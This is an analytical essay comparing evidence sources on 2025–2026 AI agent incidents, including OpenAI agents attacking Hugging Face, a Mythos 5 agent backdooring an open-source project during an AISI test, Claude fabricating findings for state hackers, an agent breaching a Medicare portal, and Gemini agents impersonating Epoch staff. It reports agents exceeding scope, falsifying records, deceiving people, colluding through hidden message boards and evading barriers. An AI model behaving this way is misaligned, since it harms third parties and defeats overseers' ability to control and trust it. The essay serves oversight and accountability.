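- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour, which OpenAI asked to add

The agreement let the outside evaluators study the agents, but it did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also left out the extent of the security breach, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

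METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Its team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The agreed period began on 26 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical from those days.

An appendix to their report shows how much the findings depended on access. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It first provided about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more, and handed over the full contents of the message board only late on the final day. Wijk and colleagues said in their draft after the visit that they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with what they had because reconstructing the rest would take much more time.

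OpenAI then invited them back. During the second visit, in early August, they found that the selected transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen with a simple search, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. They found the certain or likely author of 99.

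The extra data changed the report a great deal. The team discovered the falsified tool-call records only on the third visit. Only then did they also learn that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was usually the name of the main coordinator. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the exercise had ended after the planned two days, the same three people could have given the public an equally independent report that missed both facts. The team had six days of access in total, and OpenAI decided how much to allow at every stage.

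OpenAI also used its right to redact the published text. It limited verbatim reasoning to 30 extracts, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model and some figures about the experiments, such as the agents' budgets. Readers are told only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so they cannot work out what share of them found the board.

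Tact may have shaped the report more than the formal redactions did. METR needs good relations with AI companies to be let in again, which is a different interest from a developer's commercial interest in its own report. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

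The team also had no access to the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out resampling, in which an investigator restarts a model from a chosen point in a transcript to see how often it acts the same way. Anthropic could rerun its models when it revised its account of the Claude breaches, but Wijk and colleagues had to rely on what the agents had written at the time.

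They nevertheless think that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". They have a point about access to evidence, because OpenAI could have held them to two days and the transcripts it had picked, but it ended up sharing more than a thousand transcripts that it attests were unredacted. The terms are a worse precedent, because they gave the company under investigation powers that few people would trust an airline to have over a crash investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the first evidence and could cut the result.

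### An investigation run by one of the suspects

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and three people could not have read them in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but acknowledge that they often had to defer to the agents.

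They caught several mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent's review suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

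Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that Sol was lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The bias they did notice would make the agents look less deceptive than they were, so the counts of bad conduct are more likely to be too low than too high. For example, the software missed some falsified records, so 7% is probably an underestimate. But they also worry that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The claim that the agents acted as a disciplined collective therefore deserves more caution than the finding that they knew they were out of scope, which the quotations support directly.

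Some of the evidence also depends on records that the agents might have altered. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system that they could have edited the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone materially changed the board, because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to do so.

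As they point out, no human team could have done the same work in the time available. Developers have the same problem, and Anthropic also relied on its own models for its pre-release audit. An outsider who uses the developer's model to read the developer's transcripts may well inherit the developer's blind spots.

### When the evaluator causes the incident

Evaluators read other people's transcripts and also run tests. A badly built test can cause the kind of harm that evaluators are trying to warn about.

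In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one when an agent attacked the open-source project mentioned earlier. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the Tor alert on 28 July, but the misbehaviour had been going on since 25 July.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the 122 runs and took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI later catalogued. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The total is slightly misleading because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by the Mythos 5 agent behind the fake identities. When someone publicly challenged its code, that agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had sent.

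As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately made contact with each other. One posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

AISI openly acknowledges its own part in this. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, judging the risk acceptable when models were weaker, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also accepts that live monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

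The faulty prompts explain only part of what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as AISI intended. Still, the other two incidents were similar. The Claude agents could not reach their simulated target, and many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. In all three cases, people gave a persistent agent a job that was impossible or looked impossible, and left it a way onto the internet, deliberately at AISI and by mistake at the two developers. Independence from the developer does not prevent such incidents, which happened even though neither AISI nor Irregular belongs to a developer.

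AISI's report is a self-report, like a developer's, and has some of the same weaknesses. AISI writes of finding this kind of behaviour in a "controlled evaluation", but nobody at AISI stopped the malicious code. The project's maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

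AISI also says it identified the behaviour through its own procedures. This is true, but the procedure was a general alert about network traffic. An agent that had done the same things without using Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

For these reasons, AISI's own investigation needs an outside check as much as OpenAI's did. AISI said in its report that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and that the two were still working out the scope. METR knows the problem from cheating in its own tests. The scope matters because if METR can examine only the agents' conduct, as at OpenAI, it will have little to say about why AISI left the internet open or why nobody was watching.

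### Arriving before the incident

Many of the limits on the OpenAI investigation came from its timing. OpenAI called the outsiders in after the event, and they spent two of their three visits finding out how incomplete their evidence was. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with continuing access to its runs and staff, would avoid some of these limits. Such an evaluator would already know which logs existed and could choose their own samples. They might also have seen the alert of 27 June while it was still possible to stop the agents, and asked why the run was continuing.

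It is less clear that they would have judged the alert correctly. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. AISI had complete control of its tests and all their transcripts, but it missed the attack on the open-source project for three days because nobody was reading the transcripts as they came in.

An embedded evaluator would also depend on the developer's goodwill every working day, and this would worsen the pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe in their footnote. The evaluator would need a right to publish that the developer cannot override, with narrow exceptions for such things as unfixed security flaws. Otherwise the developer could still leave out what the evaluator finds.

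## The case for threat-intelligence reports

An embedded evaluator would still mostly see tests, often run on unreleased models or with safeguards switched off. A sceptic could accept everything in the incident reports and still doubt that it applies to products on sale.

Threat-intelligence reports are the best answer to that doubt. They describe people attacking real organisations for money, a cause or a government, using released models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. These attackers keep going for months and change their approach when something fails, which few testers have the time to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who used Claude in their intrusions. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and posted it publicly to press for a ransom, a kind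 of harm that no benchmark measures.

Field evidence comes from attacks on real targets, but the model may still suspect that it is in a simulation, because attackers also mislead it about the task. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. The job may therefore have looked to Claude much like an evaluation.

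### How analysts build a report

At an AI company, software flags customer accounts for suspicious use. Analysts then link related accounts, study what the customers asked for and what the model did, ban the accounts and warn those affected. Sometimes the lead comes from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

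The company that runs a model can see prompts and replies even for attacks that failed, but not what the attacker did by hand or with another company's model. Attackers can also hide among the company's legitimate customers. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. If attackers run an open model on their own machines, its developer has no record of the attack.

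A security vendor works from malware samples, traces on victims' computers and the servers that attackers use. It can often use these to show that an attack took place. It can also publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems.

The vendor usually has to infer that AI was involved. In an October 2025 report quoted by The Stack, the security firm Volexity expressed high confidence that an attacker it called UTA0388 had used language models, but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It relied on the pace and variety of the campaigns, along with "nonsensical decisions". The inference is reasonable, but the method is best at catching clumsy uses of AI, because an agent that worked at a human pace and made sensible choices would look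 like a person.

Both kinds of analyst start from an attack, so they mainly record misuse. Their job is to identify the attacker and limit the damage, and a victim has little reason to care whether the model went beyond the attacker's instructions. It can also be hard to say what would count as going beyond instructions that set few limits. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates often gave the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen credential, and left the details to it.

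A false report to the operator is easier to recognise. The genre's best-known case contains some, although Anthropic mentions them only in passing.

### Claude's false reports to its attackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and says is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

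Anthropic's main claim is that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic inferred this from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. This evidence gives good reason to think that nobody was typing each command, but calculating a percentage also requires deciding what to count.

Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10–20% of the "total effort" does not seem to be based on time. In an example from the report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. That would make the human share of the time about 3 or 4%. Either the example is atypical or Anthropic counted something else, and Anthropic does not explain which.

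The shorter announcement on Anthropic's website makes the broader claim that AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign". A campaign includes building the framework, choosing targets, and whatever other teams did with the access that the attackers apparently handed over to them. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so it could not measure the whole campaign.

The evidence of misbehaviour takes up one paragraph of the full report. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" while working autonomously. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this need an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

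The intrusions were misuse, since the operators had asked for them, but nobody had asked for false results. The paragraph is valuable because it describes a released model giving false information to a user who badly needed the truth, with no automatic scorer to fool. System cards had already described made-up results in tests and in developers' internal use, where a reader might blame an odd scenario or an unfinished model.

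The paragraph gives little other detail. It uses "frequently" without giving a number, and the website announcement omits the word, mentioning only that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or passed off public information as secret. Someone who read only the announcement would think the problem was rarer.

Neither version gives an example, so the kind of failure is also hard to identify. The model might have made up a credential, copied a real one that had expired, or misread a failed login as a success. Only the first is clearly fabrication. A few lines of transcript, with the claim next to the login result, would have shown which of these happened.

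Claude's false claims also affect how far the rest of the report can be trusted. The framework had Claude keep detailed records during the attack, including what it had found and stolen. An investigator who relied on those records would be relying on a model that exaggerated. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how, and it used Claude extensively to analyse the investigation's data. The outside team at OpenAI had the same difficulty when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of Sol's own attack.

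### What the critics asked for

A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected the claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The original figure, meant to show that no human could have kept up, was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. The argument still holds, since nobody can issue several commands a second for long, and the full report gives the lower rate. But this was a bad mistake in an announcement written for the general public.

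Security researchers had the more basic complaint that the report left out standard technical details. The Stack quotes a consultant, posting as Kostas T, who objected that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise and summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist called djnn listed what such reports normally contain, including domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools, and the addresses and dates of phishing emails. Anthropic's report included none of these, not even the names of the open-source tools that the attackers used.

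AI companies could evidently publish more than Anthropic did. The month before, OpenAI had published a threat report that mapped attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its claims were also more modest. In a passage quoted by The Stack, OpenAI describes some of the code as prototypes typical of malware of low to middling maturity.

Anthropic's best defence for not publishing indicators is that, according to its report, it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Indicators can be sent privately to the people who need them, whereas publishing them shows the attackers what to change. But everyone else then has to trust Anthropic's account of the campaign, and Anthropic did little to help with that. The news site BleepingComputer reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Anthropic did not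 answer the site's requests for technical information.

The critics were right that outsiders could not check the report, but the indicators they wanted would have settled less than they implied. With a list of network addresses, another company might have found the same attackers in its own logs and confirmed that the campaign was real. Only the session records could show whether Claude or a person had chosen a given step, or whether Claude had lied about an earlier one. A convincing report would need both direct evidence of the AI's role and details that let others trace the attack. Anthropic had that evidence but published no such details, while Volexity could document the attack but had to infer the AI's role.

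### The ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the security vendor ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESET named it PromptLock and had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. PromptLock ran an open OpenAI model locally to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET was well placed to add something new, because no AI company would have found this in its account logs.

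ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. But in its 27 August press release, ESET added that the threat PromptLock represented was "very real".

NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that researchers at New York University wrote PromptLock. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, told the news site CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during its final tests. ESET had known only that the uploader was in the United States, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

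ESET updated its post on 3 September, arguing that the news supported its view of PromptLock as a proof of concept and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The second claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but most readers would take the word to imply a criminal and a victim, and PromptLock had neither. Raz thought the coverage was so widespread because PromptLock had been presented as a discovery "in the wild".

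A malware sample can show what a program does, but it may not reveal who wrote it or whether anyone has used it. PromptLock also provides little evidence about the conduct of the model it uses, which, as far as anyone can tell, did what the program's prompts told it to do. The requests to the model and the signs of its behaviour might show more, but CyberScoop reports that the NYU team withheld these records because attackers could use them.

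Still, ESET deserves some credit for publishing the fingerprints of seven samples and a description specific enough for the people who made them to recognise their work and get in touch. The public record was correct within about a week. Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the GTG-1002 report in this way, because it contained almost nothing that an outsider could recognise.

### How eight groups became 80% of ransomware

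The mistake about PromptLock concerned one program. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) made a broader mistake in estimating how many attacks involve AI. It analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that AI drove 80% of them. Two of its four authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two were from Safe Security, a vendor.

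The paper classified certain ransomware groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by them, without looking for AI in each attack. This gave 2,272 attacks, or 80.83%. The paper's table lists eight groups whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the percentage, though given to two decimal places, depends on eight yes-or-no judgments.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited beside the group's name |
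|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security vendor |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security vendor |
| Funksec | 74 | Security vendor |

The advisories come from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. None of those the paper cites mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025), who covered the dispute for the security company Socket. Four groups' entries in the table cite only a CISA advisory, and excluding those groups lowers the share from 81% to 20%. The article cited for Akira is about what the group might do in 2025, so it isn't evidence of what the group did in the two years before. Excluding Akira as well lowers the share to 9%.

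Even 9% would overstate AI's role, because a group that once used a chatbot to draft an email has not used AI in every attack since. The paper also applies the AI label loosely in other places, listing WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The paper is dated April 2025, and Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) presented the 80% figure as an established finding in the second quarter of that year. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, as calling the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its claim about them untrue. MIT Sloan took the paper down only around the end of October, in response to public criticism, and said the paper was being updated in light of recent reviews. It also removed references to the paper from an article on its website, Church's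 *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*.

Michael Siegel, a co-author, told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. He is right that a measure is needed, but this is a strange defence of a paper that already states the percentage in its title.

This was bad research, and it would be unfair to judge every vendor by it. But better researchers would have faced the same gap in the evidence. Reports on ransomware usually identify the group responsible but rarely establish which tools a person used to write the code or the emails. Anyone who wants a total has to make an assumption about the tools, and a vendor that sells protection has little reason to make a cautious one.

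### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse addresses much of the criticism of its GTG-1002 report. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, names malware and tools, and lists indicators such as attackers' network addresses, domains and Telegram group IDs. It also gives more counts. For example, the hacktivist with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

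Another company, Microsoft, had also described part of one case. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage actor took over systems at companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. According to a news summary carried by Pipes (2026), Microsoft attributed such attacks to Russian state-sponsored hackers.

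Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks has much better support than its account of GTG-1002 had when it was announced. The Microsoft and Anthropic reports may not be fully independent, since Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners and had Microsoft's report available when it published its own. Microsoft's report makes it more credible that the attacks happened, but the evidence for what Claude did in them is still in Anthropic's logs.

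The September report includes no transcripts. The closest it comes is a few descriptions, in its section on propaganda, of Claude objecting to a request. Claude refused to name real people as militants in order to draw security action against them, so the user switched to anonymous sources. When Claude flagged the political weighting in a scheme for scoring staff, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and carried on. These descriptions are useful evidence of how a released model's safeguards work in real use, and of how little effort it can take to get round them. But they are Anthropic's paraphrases, and Anthropic does not say how many similar requests Claude carried out.

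Anthropic's cyber case studies do not repeat the remark about Claude inventing results. The problem may have become rarer, or the analysts may no longer have thought it worth mentioning. Some attackers apparently still didn't trust their agents' claims. One group's workflow retested each finding before adding it to a report, and another group instructed its agents to require evidence. Careful criminals might check a human assistant's work in the same way, so this is weak evidence that the problem persisted. Anthropic could make it much stronger by reporting how many of the agents' claims failed those checks.

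The group that tested its findings twice also kept a file setting out the scope for each target. The file offers a rare chance to check whether an attacker's agents stayed within a written limit, as an evaluator would in a test, but Anthropic does not report whether they did.

The new counts do not measure how often models misbehave. The hacktivist broke into 14 of 42 targets, but that figure measures the attacker's success and would be the same whether Claude had reported its work honestly or made up half of it. Anthropic also says that its cases are not typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Estimating how often Claude deceives its users would require a sample drawn from all sessions, including those that never looked suspicious.

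The report also has little on the models that caused most concern in tests, including the one with the worst results in Anthropic's own scope test. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what those two models can do in harmful cyber work, which may partly explain the absence. Limiting Mythos 5 to vetted partners may also have contributed, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

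Threat-intelligence reports cover attacks that somebody wanted from the start, so even a complete record of them would leave out the unrequested behaviour that made the summer's incidents alarming. When an agent breaks into a hospital on a criminal's instructions, the case shows that it can be misused, but not what it would do if a hospital administrator asked it to fix a printer.

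## The case for practitioners and affected organisations

If the administrator's agent went wrong, the administrator and the owners of the systems it touched would be the first people able to find out. Most such people know little about AI models and never set out to study one. But they hold records that the developer cannot edit, withhold or forget to search. They can also be the first to go public, as Hugging Face was after the July attack on it.

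### What Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did

According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, three days before OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its side. The public would therefore have learned of the attack even if OpenAI had never looked, but might not have learned who was behind it.

Hugging Face followed up on 27 July with a technical timeline. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), written by a threat-intelligence firm, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt them from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base, so the reconstruction did not depend on OpenAI's transcripts.

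The firm also had its own evidence. During the attack, the agents stored working files in two public repositories on Hugging Face. Through its monitoring, the firm catalogued 544 items there and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools, command output and stolen files.

The timestamps on these files can be checked against OpenAI's transcripts. The last upload came at 01:38 UTC on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues found a mass stoppage in the transcripts at around 01:30. If both used the same time zone, two separate sets of records agree to within minutes on when this odd event happened. The uploads might have ended for some other reason, but no developer can provide this kind of corroboration alone.

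The outside records are much weaker on who attacked and why. The SC Media article describes "an autonomous AI agent" whose apparent goal was to get the solution to its test. Although the firm had the attackers' own tools, it mistook some 700 agents for one and probably missed that they were mainly interested in the scorer. A server log can record a command without showing which agent sent it or why.

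Victims also have a stake in how an incident is described. Scientific American, citing Hugging Face's blog post, described the disclosed damage as limited. This may well be right, but a company that stores its users' models and data has an obvious reason to reassure them.

### The Medicare portal

The most detailed record from an affected organisation is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that nobody wrote for publication. The Australian government tabled them in parliament on 23 November 2026, after a senator requested them. They concern a breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. The technology news site Information Age has arranged them into a day-by-day timeline.

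OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, so it broke into the Medicare portal. The job had nothing to do with hacking, which makes the case more relevant to ordinary users than a capture-the-flag task.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from the agency's penetration testers and took the portal offline that evening.

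The documents are very good evidence of how the agency responded, because officials wrote them as events unfolded. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff worried about whether OpenAI would publish the case. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied that he would ask OpenAI to say nothing in public "without mutual agreement". No incident report would have included that exchange. It suggests that victims, like developers, sometimes prefer to keep a case quiet.

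The documents about the breach are less independent than they look. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, nearly 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or established ongoing access. Eight days later, officials sent the minister a briefing that reported no evidence of the same things, listed in the same order. That day, the agency's security staff were still checking their logs to make sure that the agent had done only what OpenAI had described.

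The staff may have confirmed part of this by then. But a minister could easily have mistaken the briefing for the agency's own finding, when at least some of it seems to have come from OpenAI's email. The log review was the right way to check, and only the agency could do it. The review was limited by what the portal had recorded in June and how much of that survived until September.

### Two accounts of the same attack

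Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, did notice the AI agents that attacked it. Its report *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) covers three events in October 2026 in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs also published an account, and the two complement each other unusually well because each organisation had evidence that the other lacked.

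TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports both sides' accounts. Trajectory Labs was testing what agents would do with an impossible task while the model's built-in safeguards were on. It asked the agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and the benchmark's private evaluation logs.

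Epoch spotted the activity and set up a "hotline" that let the agents write to its employees, instead of simply blocking them. It also planted a decoy on the site. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages through the hotline. In some messages they posed as real Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the data. Trajectory Labs discovered the attack separately, by reading its transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

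Epoch could report what reached its site and that the agents had accessed no private data, but it could not tell which model was attacking it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch says it has not independently verified. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google knows about the case, and Google could presumably confirm the model from its own records. Until it does, Trajectory Labs is the public's only source for the model's identity, the detail that matters most to Google's customers.

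The transcripts also showed that the agents had used a shared store of software packages as a message board, which no log at Epoch could have captured. OpenAI's agents had done much the same in July. If Trajectory Labs has identified the model correctly, agents from two developers came up with the same trick.

Epoch placed the decoy where agents looking for a way in would find it, so the 36,411 requests are evidence of persistence but little evidence of how hard the agents would have tried to get into an ordinary site. Reports also differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico gives 80, perhaps because 80 took part and about half of them targeted the website.

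The event of 23 October is better evidence of misbehaviour than the one on 20 October, although fewer agents seem to have been involved. By then the two organisations had agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site, and when Trajectory Labs blocked their route, one of them found another. On 20 October an agent could have treated Epoch's public website as a permitted place to look for answers, but by 23 October it had to get past a barrier its operator had put up to keep it away.

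AndreyEx (2026) points out that from 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents then sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy, the largest number in the case, but in a test that the site's owner had accepted. In another episode, an agent obtained credentials and completed its task, which sounds worse than it was because the agent was working on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site.

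Trajectory Labs' account is more believable because it reflects badly on the organisation itself. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted running the experiment without Epoch's consent and relying too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

These safeguards make the case important, because AISI and OpenAI had tested their agents with the cyber classifiers off. Trajectory Labs' instructions were still extreme, and few customers would knowingly give an agent a task with no answer and forbid it to stop. But a customer could do so by accident, for instance by asking for a document that someone has deleted.

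### Fragments nobody recognises

Unlike Epoch, the two organisations that Anthropic first contacted about its breaches had detected nothing, and Services Australia found out only through an email. Anyone who argues for relying on victims to report attacks has to explain how the victims would learn of them.

Practitioners and affected organisations sometimes see part of what happened but cannot tell that it is AI misbehaviour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) records that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It quotes a BleepingComputer report that PyPI's automated defences removed the package. Those defences presumably treated it like any other malware.

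Willison's *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026) quotes a stranger example from the New York Times. Two sources told the newspaper that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. An official who saw one would have had no reason to suspect anything other than a careless applicant.

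Organisations that recognise an attack may worry about the consequences of reporting it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* describes a meeting where a US government task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks without fear of legal repercussions. An affected party's independence from the developer is therefore most useful when the party noticed the attack, understood it and was willing to talk about it.

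### What practitioners can tell us

Practitioners have a better chance of noticing misbehaviour, at least when they run the agent themselves, because they can compare what they asked for with what they got. But *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026), from the newsletter Risky Bulletin, questions whether an ordinary customer would notice a rented model leaving the company network when leading AI developers and AISI took days to notice agents leaving their tests. The customer probably wouldn't, unless they already monitored outgoing traffic closely. A customer is more likely to catch a false report, by trying to use a credential or reproduce a flaw that the agent claims to have found.

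Some of the best first-hand accounts come from people who were not running an agent themselves. In the AISI incident, the maintainer of the open-source project and a bystander met the agent in a public discussion thread. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. When the bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work.

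Neither person knew which model they were dealing with, or that it was taking a test, but they reached the right conclusion about the code while the agent was still working and before AISI had noticed anything wrong. They could not have known why the agent had chosen them, because only the transcripts could show that. According to The Hacker News, a repository's name happened to match a keyword from the exercise, and the agent mistakenly built a plan around the match.

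The German wiki case comes with far more material. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026 by four researchers, presents about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on an old programmers' wiki. The agents were doing a timed web-research task, not a security test, but they used the wiki to trade answers and share ways round their sandbox restrictions. Anyone can download the posts from the researchers. The wiki keeps most past edits, so the researchers could also restore deleted pages.

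The researchers acknowledge that they have only what the agents posted, not their chains of thought, and that they attributed the agents to OpenAI mainly because the agents said they were OpenAI's. An impostor could say the same, but OpenAI later acknowledged the event as a misalignment incident, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had first declined to respond to findings it had not been able to review.

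The agents were easy to tell from people because the wiki had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its moderator suffered most, and kept deleting posts while, according to collusion.wiki, the agents impersonated the site's moderators. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, within a week, volunteers were finding more sites where agents had gathered. They could search for similar traces because the researchers' work had shown them what to look for.

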